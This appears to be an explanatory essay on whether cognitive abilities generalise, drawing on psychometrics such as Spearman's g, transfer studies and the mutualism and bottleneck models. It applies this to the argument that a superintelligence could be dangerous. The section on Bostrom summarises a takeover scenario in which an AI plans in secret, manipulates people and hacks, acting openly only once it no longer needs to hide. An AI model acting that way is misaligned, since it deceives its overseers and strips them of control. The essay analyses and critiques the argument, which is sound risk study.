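# Does a cognitive advantage carry over from one task to another, and would that make a superhuman mind dangerous?

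## What does it mean for a cognitive advantage to be general?

A cognitive capacity is any mental ability on which two minds, human or artificial, can be compared, such as memory, speed of thought or reasoning. An advantage in one capacity is general to the extent that it comes with or causes advantages in others. Psychologists have measured differences in people's cognitive capacities for more than a century, and have long asked how general human abilities are. The question also matters to a common argument that a superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, could be dangerous. The argument assumes that a mind with more memory, more speed or better reasoning than any human would be better at many tasks at once, including strategy, conflict and invention.

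The word "general" covers four different claims, though. One school class is enough to tell them apart:

1. Abilities correlate across individuals. Pupils with good marks in French tend to have good marks in mathematics.
2. Abilities correlate because of a shared cause. A few pupils cannot see the blackboard, and their marks suffer in every subject that the teacher writes up on it.
3. Raising one ability raises others. A pupil takes extra French lessons, and the mathematics marks go up as well.
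4. Being better at tasks brings power over events. The pupil with the best marks grows up to run the town.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

### Working memory, speed, reasoning and transfer

Working memory is the ability to hold a few items in mind while operating on them. For example, adding 3 to each digit of a phone number as you repeat it takes working memory, whereas repeating the number unchanged takes only short-term memory. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) used a harder task of this kind in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. Participants see four digits in four boxes. After the digits vanish, eight additions and subtractions flash up one at a time, each for one of the boxes, and participants type in the four final results.

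Processing speed is how fast a mind completes simple mental operations. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) analysed a typical test of it from a large British health study. The screen shows a key that pairs shapes with numbers, and people have 60 seconds to enter the right number under as many shapes as they can. They completed 19 on average.

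Fluid reasoning means solving new problems that can't be answered from learned knowledge. In one item from the same study, the task is to find the next number in the series 150, 137, 125, 114, 104. The answer is 95, because the amount subtracted shrinks by one each time. Apart from subtraction, little of what people learn at school helps with this problem.

Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call it near transfer when the domains are closely related, as when studying algebra improves someone's geometry, and far transfer when they are only loosely related, as when studying algebra improves someone's Chinese. They admit some cases are ambiguous, but most are easy to classify.

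### Spearman's discovery

The evidence that abilities correlate goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who tested mostly schoolchildren for *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested the 24 oldest pupils of a village school in Berkshire one at a time, asking them to judge which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He also gave the pitch test to 33 boys at a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. He then compared these boys' results with their standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics, and with a ranking of their musical ability.

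Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 means that knowing one gives the other exactly. The six measures at the preparatory school make fifteen pairs, and all fifteen correlations were positive. The highest was 0.83, between Classics and French. The lowest was 0.40, between telling tones apart and music; telling tones apart correlated slightly more strongly with mathematics. The sample was tiny by present standards, since the main pitch results come from the 22 boys who took music lessons.

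Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, some of them by researchers who had denied that there was any general factor, and found positive correlations in all of them (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). The correlations are usually moderate, averaging about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which also reports a positive manifold among AI models.

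A researcher can use a table of correlations like Spearman's to compute the general factor, or *g*, the single dimension that accounts for most of what the scores have in common. In human samples, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, the standard measure of how widely scores spread. A recent genetic study, *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, reports 38.9% for 76,783 people who took four tests. The rest of the variance comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to a single test, and measurement error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

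### Two calculations

Take two tests whose scores follow the usual bell curve and correlate at 0.5. Psychologists count distance from the average in standard deviations, each worth 15 points on an IQ scale, and about one person in 44 scores more than 2 of them above average. Suppose someone scores exactly 2 above on one test. The best guess for the other test is the correlation times that score:

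0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average.

If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, someone who scores 130 on one, in IQ terms, is predicted to score 115 on the other. Actual scores scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 13 points. The average score of 100 is about 1.15 of these standard deviations below the prediction, so on a bell curve this person has an 88% chance of scoring above average on the second test, but only a 12% chance of scoring 130 or higher. A person who is excellent at one thing is therefore very probably better than average at the other, but probably not excellent at it. Spearman had already met exceptions to the overall pattern. For example, the best musician at the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually. If we know the size of the correlation, we can calculate how often such cases should occur.

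The other calculation concerns whole batteries of tests. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the largest possible share of their variance, and researchers often use it as an estimate of the general factor. Let there be *k* tests, each scaled to a variance of 1, so that the total variance is *k*, and let every pair correlate at *r*, with *r* above zero. The best weights are then equal. Each is 1/√*k*, because the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. The weighted sum has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, and its share of the total is

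(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

For ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component accounts for 5.5/10, or 55%, of the variance. This percentage depends on the number of tests as well as the correlations. At the same correlation, it is 75% for two tests and 50.5% for a hundred. Even when ten tests are uncorrelated, the first component accounts for 10%, so a high percentage from a small number of tests is less impressive than it looks.

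A common-factor model, by contrast, excludes the variance specific to each test. In the simple case above, it would give a share of exactly *r*, or 50%, however many tests there were. When Cox and colleagues applied both methods to the same four tests, the first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance and the common factor for 40%.

Both calculations describe only the range of people whose scores went into them, so they don't justify predictions beyond it. For a mind 20 standard deviations above average in working memory, the first formula gives 10 standard deviations above average for everything else, but no such person has ever taken a test. On a true bell curve, even 7 standard deviations above average would be rarer than one in all the people who have ever lived. Tests aren't designed for the extremes either. Gottfredson notes in *g Theory* that intelligence tests distinguish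 people best between IQ 70 and 130, or within 2 standard deviations of the average.

There are signs that the correlations are not fixed even among humans. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found that the positive manifold was stable from 1992 to 2016 in a select group, Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers. It contrasts this with representative Austrian samples, in which the manifold had weakened over about twenty years. It also mentions a common assumption that *g* predicts less among people of high ability. An artificial mind is outside the human population, so we cannot use a correlation of 0.5 between memory and reasoning across people to predict how closely the two would be related in a machine.

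### From correlation to cause

Spearman concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate entirely because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but added that such an important law needed far more evidence. The inference may be right, but the correlations alone cannot establish it. The percentage of variance that the first principal component explains depends only on *k* and *r*, whatever produced the correlations.

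*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes two interpretations of *g*. The more common one treats *g* as a real attribute that causes people to do well on tests. The other treats it as a consequence of how they did, just as a decathlete's points total summarises the results of ten events without causing them. Reading and vocabulary might likewise correlate because each improves the other, without a third ability causing both.

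If there is a shared cause, it need not be a mental ability either. When Cox and colleagues corrected their four tests for age and sex, the common factor's share fell from 40% to 32%. Some of the overlap had come from the mix of people in the sample, because they were aged 44 to 81 and scores on tests of this kind decline with age. Deary and colleagues regard the general factor as a universal finding but describe its cause as a mystery.

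### From cause to improvement

Even if abilities share a cause, raising one does not necessarily raise the rest. Two thermometers in a room agree because the room warms both, but holding a match under one does not change the other's reading.

Gottfredson argues that *g* is a real biological trait with roots in genes and brains, and so firmly accepts a shared cause. Yet Gottfredson sees no compelling evidence that education, brain training, nutrition or drugs have raised anyone's maximum level of *g*, apart from catch-up growth in people with a nutritional deficiency. Training experiments are consistent with this. In *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents*, working memory correlated with skill at algebra, but training it did not improve algebra. Gobet and Sala combined the results of many training programmes, from memory drills to chess and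 music lessons. They found that training improved performance on similar tasks (near transfer), but its effect on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) was about zero once they corrected for unpublished results and counted only studies in which the comparison group also had an activity to do.

The algebra study suggests that practice makes people more efficient without enlarging the capacity that algebra relies on. If so, we can learn little from these experiments about what would happen if someone could enlarge that capacity.

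Correlations between people can be a poor guide to which abilities rise together within one person. Schmiedek and colleagues had 101 young adults do nine tasks on about 100 days each. The general factor was much weaker in one person's daily ups and downs than in the differences between people. With long-term practice gains removed, people tended to recall lists and pairs better on days when their working memory was better, but they were no faster than usual. For almost all the tasks, the correlations between people predicted one person's daily scores no better than that person's own average did. Daily fluctuations are small and brief, though, so a lasting increase in some capacity might behave differently.

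Changes between generations are similarly uneven. Average test scores rose over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and *To g or Not to g?* notes that the gains tend to be larger on tests of fluid reasoning than on tests of learned knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether general ability rose or only some of its parts did.

### From ability to power

Getting better at tasks does not necessarily bring power over events. Deary and colleagues count intelligence among the best predictors of job performance. The correlations are moderate, and somewhat higher in complex occupations. Brighter children are also moderately more likely to rise above their parents' occupational status, though education and their parents' affluence also contribute. Gottfredson compares the advantage to a tailwind that is weak in some parts of life and strong in others. She finds it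 largest when tasks are complex and people must do them on their own.

But someone can do a job well and still have little say in what happens. Power depends on ability, but also on money, allies and position, which mental tests don't measure. A mayor who got average marks may have more power than the best mathematician in town, after thirty years of doing people favours.

The link between cognitive advantage and power can also be stronger than the moderate correlations suggest. When a single vote decides an election, a slight edge in campaigning wins all the power of the office. The power a cognitive advantage brings therefore depends on the contest as well as the size of the advantage.

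## How does the argument run from general ability to a dangerous superintelligence?

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

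Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out that condition.

Good defined the machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so he didn't have to show that being better at one means being better at others. By that definition, the machine is better than people at design, military planning and politics. But engineers might build a machine that was superhuman only at design, and we can't infer from the definition whether its other abilities would also become superhuman.

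### From better design to control

Which abilities would a machine need in order to take control? The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014):

- intelligence amplification, or making itself or its successors more intelligent
- strategizing, or planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition
- social manipulation, such as persuading a country to take some course of action
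- hacking, which could bring in money or give the machine control of military robots
- technology research, including research on weapons
- economic productivity, which earns money that can buy influence.

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with an AI that depends on its human programmers. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, an intelligence explosion makes it strongly superintelligent. It then uses its strategizing superpower to plan in secret, and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy.

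The AI need not start with all six superpowers. Bostrom argues that a system with enough skill at intelligence amplification could develop any other intellectual abilities it lacked. Other starting points seem possible too, since a machine that was good at making money could pay programmers to improve it, and a persuasive one could convince them to do so.

Bostrom's machine would work directly on the ability it lacked, much as an engineer who can't fly can still build an aeroplane. Psychologists wouldn't call this transfer, so the lack of far transfer in people doesn't refute Bostrom's point. The point does, however, depend heavily on a single skill, building minds with chosen abilities.

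*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a version of the argument that relies less on general ability. AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, which could lead to new weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled autocracies. In this version, a machine with only one superhuman ability might be dangerous, because people could misuse its discoveries.

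For a machine to take control on its own account, the argument needs more. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing intelligent machines.
2. That machine can build a better designer in turn, and so on for many generations, without the gains petering out.
3. Abilities such as strategy, persuasion and hacking rise along with the ability to design.
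4. A machine far enough ahead of people in those abilities could take control from them.
5. At least one such machine would have goals that conflict with human ones, and nobody would correct it in time.

Premise 3 concerns generality. Premise 4 is the step from ability to power. Bostrom supports it by claiming that humans dominate other animals because of slightly greater mental faculties, although critics attribute much of this dominance to human society. Premise 5 concerns goals, and someone could accept the other four premises and still reject it.

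### The argument without the word "intelligence"

The philosopher David Chalmers worked out the first three premises in detail. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with a version in ordinary terms. There will be AI at the human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. (Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.)

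This version assumes that intelligence is a single thing we can measure in both people and machines. Many researchers dispute that, so Chalmers rebuilds the argument from specific capacities. One capacity, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G can build systems with still more. Programming ability might be an example. Another, H, is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. Most capacities like H don't amplify themselves, so we should expect them to grow explosively only if they increase along with one that does.

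Chalmers defines two ways in which one capacity can rise with another. Let G(*a*) be the amount of G that system *a* has, always a positive number. G strictly tracks H if, whenever *a* has more G than *b*,

H(*a*) / H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*) / G(*b*).

A system with twice as much G as another must have at least twice as much H. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system has more H than that. Systems with that much G must also be possible, because otherwise the condition could hold simply because no system had enough G to test it. Loose tracking doesn't limit how much extra G is needed for a little more H.

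G′ is the highest level of G that a system can build into another. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can build a system with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ along the line of ever-better systems that begins with us. Chalmers then needs only two premises: some G is self-amplifying, and this G loosely tracks H along the same line. It follows that there will be systems with far more G and H than any human, unless something, which Chalmers calls a defeater, stops people or machines from using their ability to build them.

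The proof is short. Suppose people have a G of 10 and can build a system with a G of 11, which is 1.1 times as much. Because G strictly tracks G′, the new system can build at least 1.1 times what people could, or 12.1. The generation after that reaches 13.3, and after *n* generations G is at least

10 × 1.1ⁿ.

On these numbers, G takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. It would take seven if each generation doubled G. Chalmers's argument doesn't require endless growth, since a hundredfold increase might well be enough for superintelligence.

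### Three ways that H might depend on G

How much H does all this G bring? The table gives three possibilities, with people again at a G of 10.

| | G = 10 (people) | G = 100 | G = 1,000 | G = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = G/10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| H = log₁₀ G | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| H = 1 − 1/G | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

When H is proportional to G, as in the top row, G strictly tracks H, and H explodes at the same rate.

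With the logarithm, tracking is only loose. H can reach any level, because it passes *y* once G passes 10 to the power *y*. But H only doubles when G rises tenfold from 10 to 100, and each 10% increase in G adds about 0.04 to H. For H to reach a hundred times the human level, G would have to reach 10 to the power 100, which would take 2,392 generations instead of 49. In this case H rises by the same amount each generation, although Chalmers writes that it will explode along with G. H could still rise quickly in calendar time if later generations built their successors much faster. Otherwise, strategy or persuasion could improve quite slowly even if loose tracking, which is all the formal argument requires, held true.

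The bottom row has no tracking of either kind, because H never reaches 1. Suppose H is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that someone gets right, and people get 90% of them right. No amount of G can improve on that by more than a ninth, so the headroom (the gap between the best human performance and the best possible one) is small.

But a change of scale can remove the ceiling. We could count forecasts made per error instead of the share of forecasts that are right. That number is 1/(1 − H), which here equals G, so G tracks it strictly. Both scales rank all forecasters in the same order, and under Chalmers's basic definition, a scale measures a capacity if it gets the order right. Chalmers suggests in passing that we might also want degrees on the scale to match degrees of the capacity. The forecasting example suggests that this condition is essential, because without it almost any capacity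 that rises with G could pass the test.

Chalmers raises a similar worry about G, which is that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean.

For a question about danger, it may be better to choose a scale by its practical effects. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 99% of the time. The extra G would hardly matter in a one-step plan, where it makes success 11% more likely, but it makes the ten-step plan nearly three times as likely to work.

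### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sums up the requirements as self-amplification, correlation and manifestation, and there is an obstacle to match each of them.

Structural obstacles, if they exist, would keep G from amplifying itself. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds both unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to a limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. If a 10% gain in one generation led to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, G would level off about 21% above where it started.

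The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection in a symposium on the paper. In his reply, Chalmers points out that the argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out shrinking gains. He accepts that a critic can then deny that such generations will keep coming, but the original paper gives a reason to expect that they will. Small differences in design ability seem to have large effects even among humans. Turing's designs led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important.

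Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, would keep systems that could build better successors from doing so. They include war, a shortage of resources, a ban and a lack of interest. A machine might decide, for example, that creating its own replacement was not in its interests. Chalmers considers these obstacles the most serious, and thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely of them. He is less sure that governments would step in. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

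Correlation obstacles are the ones that concern generality. Programming ability might explode without improving the ability to solve scientific problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers calls it "a substantive open question" how far such capacities are correlated, and warns that a correlation found in humans may not hold in artificial systems.

Even if it did hold, it would not amount to tracking. A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions, whereas strict tracking allows none and loose tracking allows none above a certain level of G. So even a solid positive manifold in people can't establish premise 3. Premise 3 also doesn't require a shared cause like the one Spearman inferred, since it would hold if designers improved each ability separately every time they built a new system.

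### Two replies to weak correlation

Suppose that, across all possible machines, design ability has little to do with strategy or persuasion. Chalmers has two replies.

The correlation between G and H need not hold across all machines. One type of system is enough, provided that G tracks H within that type and that its systems can keep building better systems of the same type. If G failed to track H in ten kinds of AI but did track it in an eleventh, the eleventh could still produce an intelligence explosion.

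This is a fair point, but it is easily overstated. We could define a type as "machines that are exactly as good at strategy as at design", and within that type G would track strategy perfectly by definition. This moves the difficulty from premise 3 to premise 2, because we would still need to know whether anyone can build such machines, and whether those machines can build better ones that are just as balanced.

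Chalmers's other reply is that G need only track H′, the ability to create systems that have H, rather than H itself. In his example, there is little reason to think that better designers are happier, but it is somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. Similarly, a machine that was hopeless at persuasion might build one that excelled at it, either as its successor or as a side project.

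Bostrom's point about intelligence amplification has the same structure, and I think it is the better of the two replies, but it has weaknesses. A designer must be able to tell when a design has worked. That is easy for chess, where a new program can play the old one a thousand times overnight, but much harder for a strategy meant to succeed over twenty years against opponents who adapt. The reply also splits the dangerous abilities among several machines, and the designer would have to want to build the strategist and be able to keep it cooperative afterwards.

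### Is there a single scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI advances along a line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weigh them, so one model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56 while another, about equally plausible, gives it a very different score. Humans are not a neutral standard either, since we can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

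Whether a machine ranks above a person in overall ability can depend on how each skill is weighted. Suppose a machine scores 9 for hacking and 2 for manual dexterity, and a person scores 4 and 8. The person has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, if both skills count equally, but the machine leads by 6.7 to 5.3 if hacking counts double.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that AI will be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and prone to errors that few humans would make. They expect people to keep an advantage somewhere as long as AI's architecture differs from ours, so they doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence that outperforms people almost everywhere. The positive manifold that Ilić and Gignac report among AI models doesn't settle whether they are right, because it comes from comparing the models with one another, and all of them could share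 the same weaknesses relative to people.

Much of this is convincing, but it weakens the argument less than it might seem to. Chalmers's version, with G and H, doesn't use an overall score. The machine in the example beats the person at hacking by 9 to 4 however the abilities are weighted, and it could use that advantage to rob a bank even though it is clumsy. A machine that was ahead of people in all six of Bostrom's superpowers could be dangerous even if it were worse than a child at tying shoelaces. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any human measure of intelligence would be centred on humans, Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about.

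Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from an excellent IQ test score, and also against inferring a lack of broad ability from one bizarre mistake. So a machine's silly errors are poor evidence that it is harmless.

Some gaps in a machine's abilities would limit it more than others. A machine that lacked dexterity could pay people to do its manual work. A machine that was bad at predicting how people would react to it would be more hampered, because its strategies and its attempts at persuasion would both suffer.

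### Is intelligence a large collection of tools?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is any central ability to amplify. His blog post *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies the idea with someone who discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve the theory itself, and can soon improve everything else. Nobody expects this to happen, because "better" is only a word for countless separate improvements. Hanson thinks that "intelligence" similarly means being good at many mental tasks.

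In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that most of the value in industry, education and business comes from many specific tools, and relatively little from the most general ones. He says innovation follows the same pattern, with many small steps and a few big ones. He sees no reason for intelligence to be an exception, and suspects that people are misled by geniuses such as the mathematician John von Neumann, whose mind they imagine was better in about five ways rather than 100,000. On this view, a brain is smart because it contains many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and uses many of them for each task.

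Hanson also describes a test that could change his mind. Researchers could put the same effort into building systems with different architectures, or overall designs, and compare the results. If the best architecture improved performance by 10%, he would keep his view. If it improved performance by a factor of 10 or 100, a single discovery could put one team far ahead of everyone else.

In the same interview, Hanson predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away, which progress since then has made very hard to defend. The many-tools view could be right even if that forecast is wrong, since a large collection of tools can grow quickly with enough money and computing power. But then we can infer little from the view about how capable the collection would become. A machine with superhuman versions of enough tools would be superhuman at the tasks they serve, whether or not the tools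 had anything in common.

Hanson's objection is stronger against premise 2. If designing minds takes thousands of separate skills, a better designer has to improve thousands of them to produce an even better designer. Gains in only a few skills would soon stop mattering, and G might level off or grow only as fast as the slowest-improving skills allowed.

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong takes seriously the possibility that it is very hard to make one mind perform well in many domains, and that a generalist will always compete poorly with specialists. His usual answer is that we could build a good generalist by networking specialists together. But he has doubts about this, since people and computers already have trouble working together, and very different artificial minds might have more.

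Armstrong illustrates the doubt with a toy model. Each mind has a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Suppose that the following minds take equal effort to build:

- (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000
- (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000
- (100, 5, 5), with a power of 2,500.

Multiplying the scores favours balance, because a very low score in one area lowers the whole product. The specialist still wins, because in this example high social intelligence takes far fewer resources to achieve than balance does.

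Armstrong then combines the social specialist with a spatial one, (5, 100, 5). If the two worked together perfectly, the pair would score (100, 100, 5), for a power of 50,000. But he supposes that they get in each other's way and score only (21, 21, 5), for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. He invented these numbers, so they are not evidence about real machines. They illustrate how much the reply to Hanson depends on the connections between specialists, since good connections make the same pair more than twenty times as powerful as bad ones do.

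Armstrong is still convinced that general intelligence is possible and is the most worrying kind. But he also concludes from the model that the most dangerous AI might have only the bare minimum of general ability, along with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow ability. A commenter on the essay adds that the AI might not need even that minimum, because a person using a purely narrow tool would supply the general ability.

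## Why do human mental abilities go together?

Whether a superhuman gain in one ability would bring gains in others depends partly on why abilities correlate. Psychologists have four main explanations: one cause affects every ability, different tests draw on some of the same small elements, abilities help one another grow, or a few processes limit performance on most tests. Any of these could produce a positive manifold, in which scores on all the tests correlate positively. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that such correlations mathematically guarantee a general factor, so the correlations are what need explaining.

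The explanations lead to fairly similar predictions about people but different ones about minds outside the human range. The calculations below compare them using tests that correlate at about 0.5 and a mind in which one component rises by 20 standard deviations. From the correlation alone, we would expect everything else to rise by 10 standard deviations, but most of the calculations give different answers. They illustrate how the mechanisms differ and aren't forecasts.

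### A common cause

The psychologist Arthur Jensen (1984) wrote that Spearman thought of the general factor, *g*, as a "mental energy" that people could apply to any task, though some tasks needed more of it. Jensen proposed a different cause, the speed of mental operations. But he insisted that *g* was not itself a mental process, because we can discover a process by observing one person, while a factor appears only when we compare several. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no *g*, because there would be no one to compare the survivor with.

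The common cause could instead be a physical property of the whole brain, such as how well its nerve fibres carry signals, which would affect every ability.

In the simplest common-cause model, each test score depends partly on the common cause and partly on something specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with the cause. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, each test must correlate with the cause at √0.5, or about 0.71. If the cause rose by 20 standard deviations, every score would rise by about 14. If only the part specific to one test rose, no other score would change. A machine with a superhuman memory score might have either kind of advantage, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

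### Shared elements

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) quotes a list of possible elements: inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills and little habits of thought. Thomson never committed himself to one physical interpretation of the elements.

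Suppose there are 100 elements, each varying from person to person with a variance of 1, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. Two tests each draw on 50 at random. About half of the elements in one test will also be in the other, so they share about 25. Because the elements are independent, the covariance of the two scores is the number of shared elements, and the variance of each score is the number of elements in that test. The correlation is therefore

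25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

The overlap varies by chance from pair to pair, usually between 20 and 30 elements, so most correlations are between 0.4 and 0.6. With 10,000 elements, nearly all the correlations would be between 0.49 and 0.51. If two tests draw on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a large pool, their correlation is about √(*p*₁*p*₂), or about 0.1 if each test uses a tenth of the elements.

Spearman thought his tables favoured a single cause, because the correlations in any two columns tended to keep a constant ratio, as they would if one factor produced them all. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, illustrates this with six invented tests that correlate with *g* at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each correlation between two tests is the product of two of these numbers, so the first two tests correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But the table would be the same if the tests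 instead drew random samples of 81%, 64%, 49%, 36%, 25% and 16% from a large pool. The first two would then correlate at √(0.81 × 0.64), which is also 0.72.

The two models differ in what happens when someone changes the mind. If one of the 100 elements rose by 20 of its own standard deviations, the tests that use it would rise by 20/√50, or 2.8 standard deviations, and the half that don't use it would not change. If an engineer improved all 50 elements behind one test equally, until its score had risen by 20 standard deviations, other tests would rise by about 10, because they share half of those elements. The correlation gives the right answer only in this case. If the engineer improved only the elements that a second test doesn't use, the second test's score would not change.

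Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, objects that any of Thomson's elements can in principle contribute to any test, so Thomson has only divided general ability into small pieces. That may be true of the pool as a whole, but each element helps with only some tests, so the choice of element matters to anyone who wants to improve a mind one element at a time.

Another of Tredoux's objections applies directly to superhuman minds. If genetic engineering doubled the number of elements in a mind, that mind might or might not solve the same problem with a smaller share of them. Thomson's model can't predict which, because it takes the share that each test uses as given. Hard problems also tend to have steps that depend on one another, so the elements can't all work at once, and something has to organise them. A mind with twice as many elements but no better organisation might gain very little.

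### Abilities that help one another grow

In a healthy lake, clear water, plants and fish may all do well together because each helps the others. Ecologists don't need a hidden "lake factor" to explain this, and van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest that minds develop in a similar way. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, and describe the growth of each ability with an equation borrowed from population biology:

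dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the present level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ stands for the ability's own limited resources, such as the size of the brain system it depends on. Without help, growth slows as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, and stops there.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The sign Σⱼ means that we add up the help from all the other abilities.

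An ability stops growing when its level xᵢ equals Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, where Kᵢ is the ability's own resources and the sum is the help it gets from the other abilities.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every K independently, so a person's resources for memory didn't predict their resources for reasoning. When they set all the Ms to zero, the final abilities didn't correlate. When they set them all to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the results well. Nothing in the simulation corresponds to that factor. One simulated person might do well because of exceptional resources for memory, another because of exceptional resources for language, and a third because they had no weak spots.

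If one of these people were given enough resources for memory to put it 20 standard deviations above average, the equations would put every other ability only 3.3 standard deviations above average, a third of what the correlation would lead us to expect. The correlation exaggerates the effect because, among ordinary people, those with good memories also tend to have good resources elsewhere, which help the other abilities too. The gains would also take time, since they come through growth and learning, so suddenly improving an adult's memory would change nothing else at first.

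The size of the gains depends heavily on M. With 16 abilities and every M at 0.05, an average person's abilities end up at four times K. At 0.06, they would end up at ten times K. At 1/15, or about 0.067, they would grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues avoid such values because endless growth is unrealistic in people. A machine that could rebuild its own parts might have stronger links between its abilities than a child does, and in this model a modest increase in M can turn limited growth into something like Good's intelligence explosion. Real resources would eventually run out, but the model doesn't predict when.

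### Bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea that tests overlap but change how the parts combine. They argue that most tests need executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress tempting wrong answers. Each test also needs processes specific to its domain, such as verbal or spatial ones.

One of their examples is the series 2, 4, 8, where the choices for the next number are 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 at once, since each number is double the one before, but 16 isn't among the choices. They have to suppress that rule and look for another. The differences between the numbers could be 2, 4 and 6, which gives 14. Letting go of the first idea is harder than the arithmetic, and puzzles made of words or shapes can require people to do the same.

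In Thomson's model the elements simply add up, so a strength can make up for a weakness. In process overlap theory this happens only within a domain. For each domain, the model adds up a person's scores on the relevant processes, after adjusting for how hard the item is:

S = Σ a(θ − b)

Here θ is the person's score on one process, b is the difficulty of the item in that domain, and a is how sharply the item separates people with different scores. The chance of meeting the domain's demands is eˢ/(1 + eˢ), which is 50% when S is 0 and approaches 100% as S grows. The chance of a right answer is the product of these chances across all the domains the item needs.

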